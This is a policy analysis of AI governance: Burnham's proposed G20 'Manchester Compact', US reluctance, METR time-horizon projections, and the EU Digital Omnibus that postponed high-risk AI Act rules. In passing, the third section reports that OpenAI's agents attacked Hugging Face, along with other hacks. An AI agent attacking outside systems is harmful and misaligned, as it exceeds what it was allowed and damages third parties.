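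Burnham now wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Britain on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: people stay in control of AI and can intervene, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public. These aims overlap a good deal with the AI Act, so the EU should find them easy to accept. Britain will also offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

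The United States will be harder to persuade. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's dismissal of international guardrails and notes that the American testing body's yearly budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. The meeting's date is another weakness. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four to four and a half months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April, it will be six to eight times as long when the leaders meet in Manchester as it was when Burnham announced the plan.

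### Did the EU postpone its rules because it did not see what was coming?

While the AI Office prepared to use its powers over frontier models, the EU delayed another part of the AI Act. A law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the requirements for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This was about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

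Critics can reasonably see the postponement as blindness. Employers will have another 16 months to use increasingly capable AI to choose between applicants before the Act's requirements apply to them. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 16-fold in that time. That would not make hiring tools 16 times as risky, but lawmakers who expected change on that scale might have wanted the protections sooner. The EU had already seen Mythos when it let the postponement go ahead.

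The other reading is that the EU knowingly gave up some protection to help its companies. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, five months before Mythos, and justified them on the grounds of European competitiveness. It also argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Requirements that nobody knows how to meet can keep small firms from using AI without protecting anyone. American pressure may also have played a part. TecnoAndroid notes that Washington now treats European technology rules as a matter for trade negotiations, though that does not show that American pressure caused the delay.

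The second reading fits the facts better. The Omnibus postponed rules for hospitals and employers but kept the August 2026 date for enforcing frontier developers' duties. A government that had failed to notice frontier AI would have had no particular reason to keep those duties on schedule, since American companies disliked them at least as much as the postponed rules. The trade could be deliberate and still be a bad one, because it relies on the assumption that the next year and a half will not matter much for the people whom high-risk AI affects. The Commission made that assumption in 2025, and neither Mythos nor the hacks led it to ask for the earlier dates to be restored.

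The EU's spending on computing power also began earlier. Von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025, and the EU was mobilising around €30 billion by November 2026. The increase may reflect greater urgency, or just higher costs and more private money in the total. Either way, the gigafactories were a response to Europe's weak position in the AI industry and would have gone ahead without Mythos.

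The AI Office is still working out how the postponed rules will operate. From December 2027, banks, public bodies and some other users of high-risk AI will have to fill in a form about how that AI affects people's fundamental rights. The Office is collecting comments on the form until 15 January 2027.
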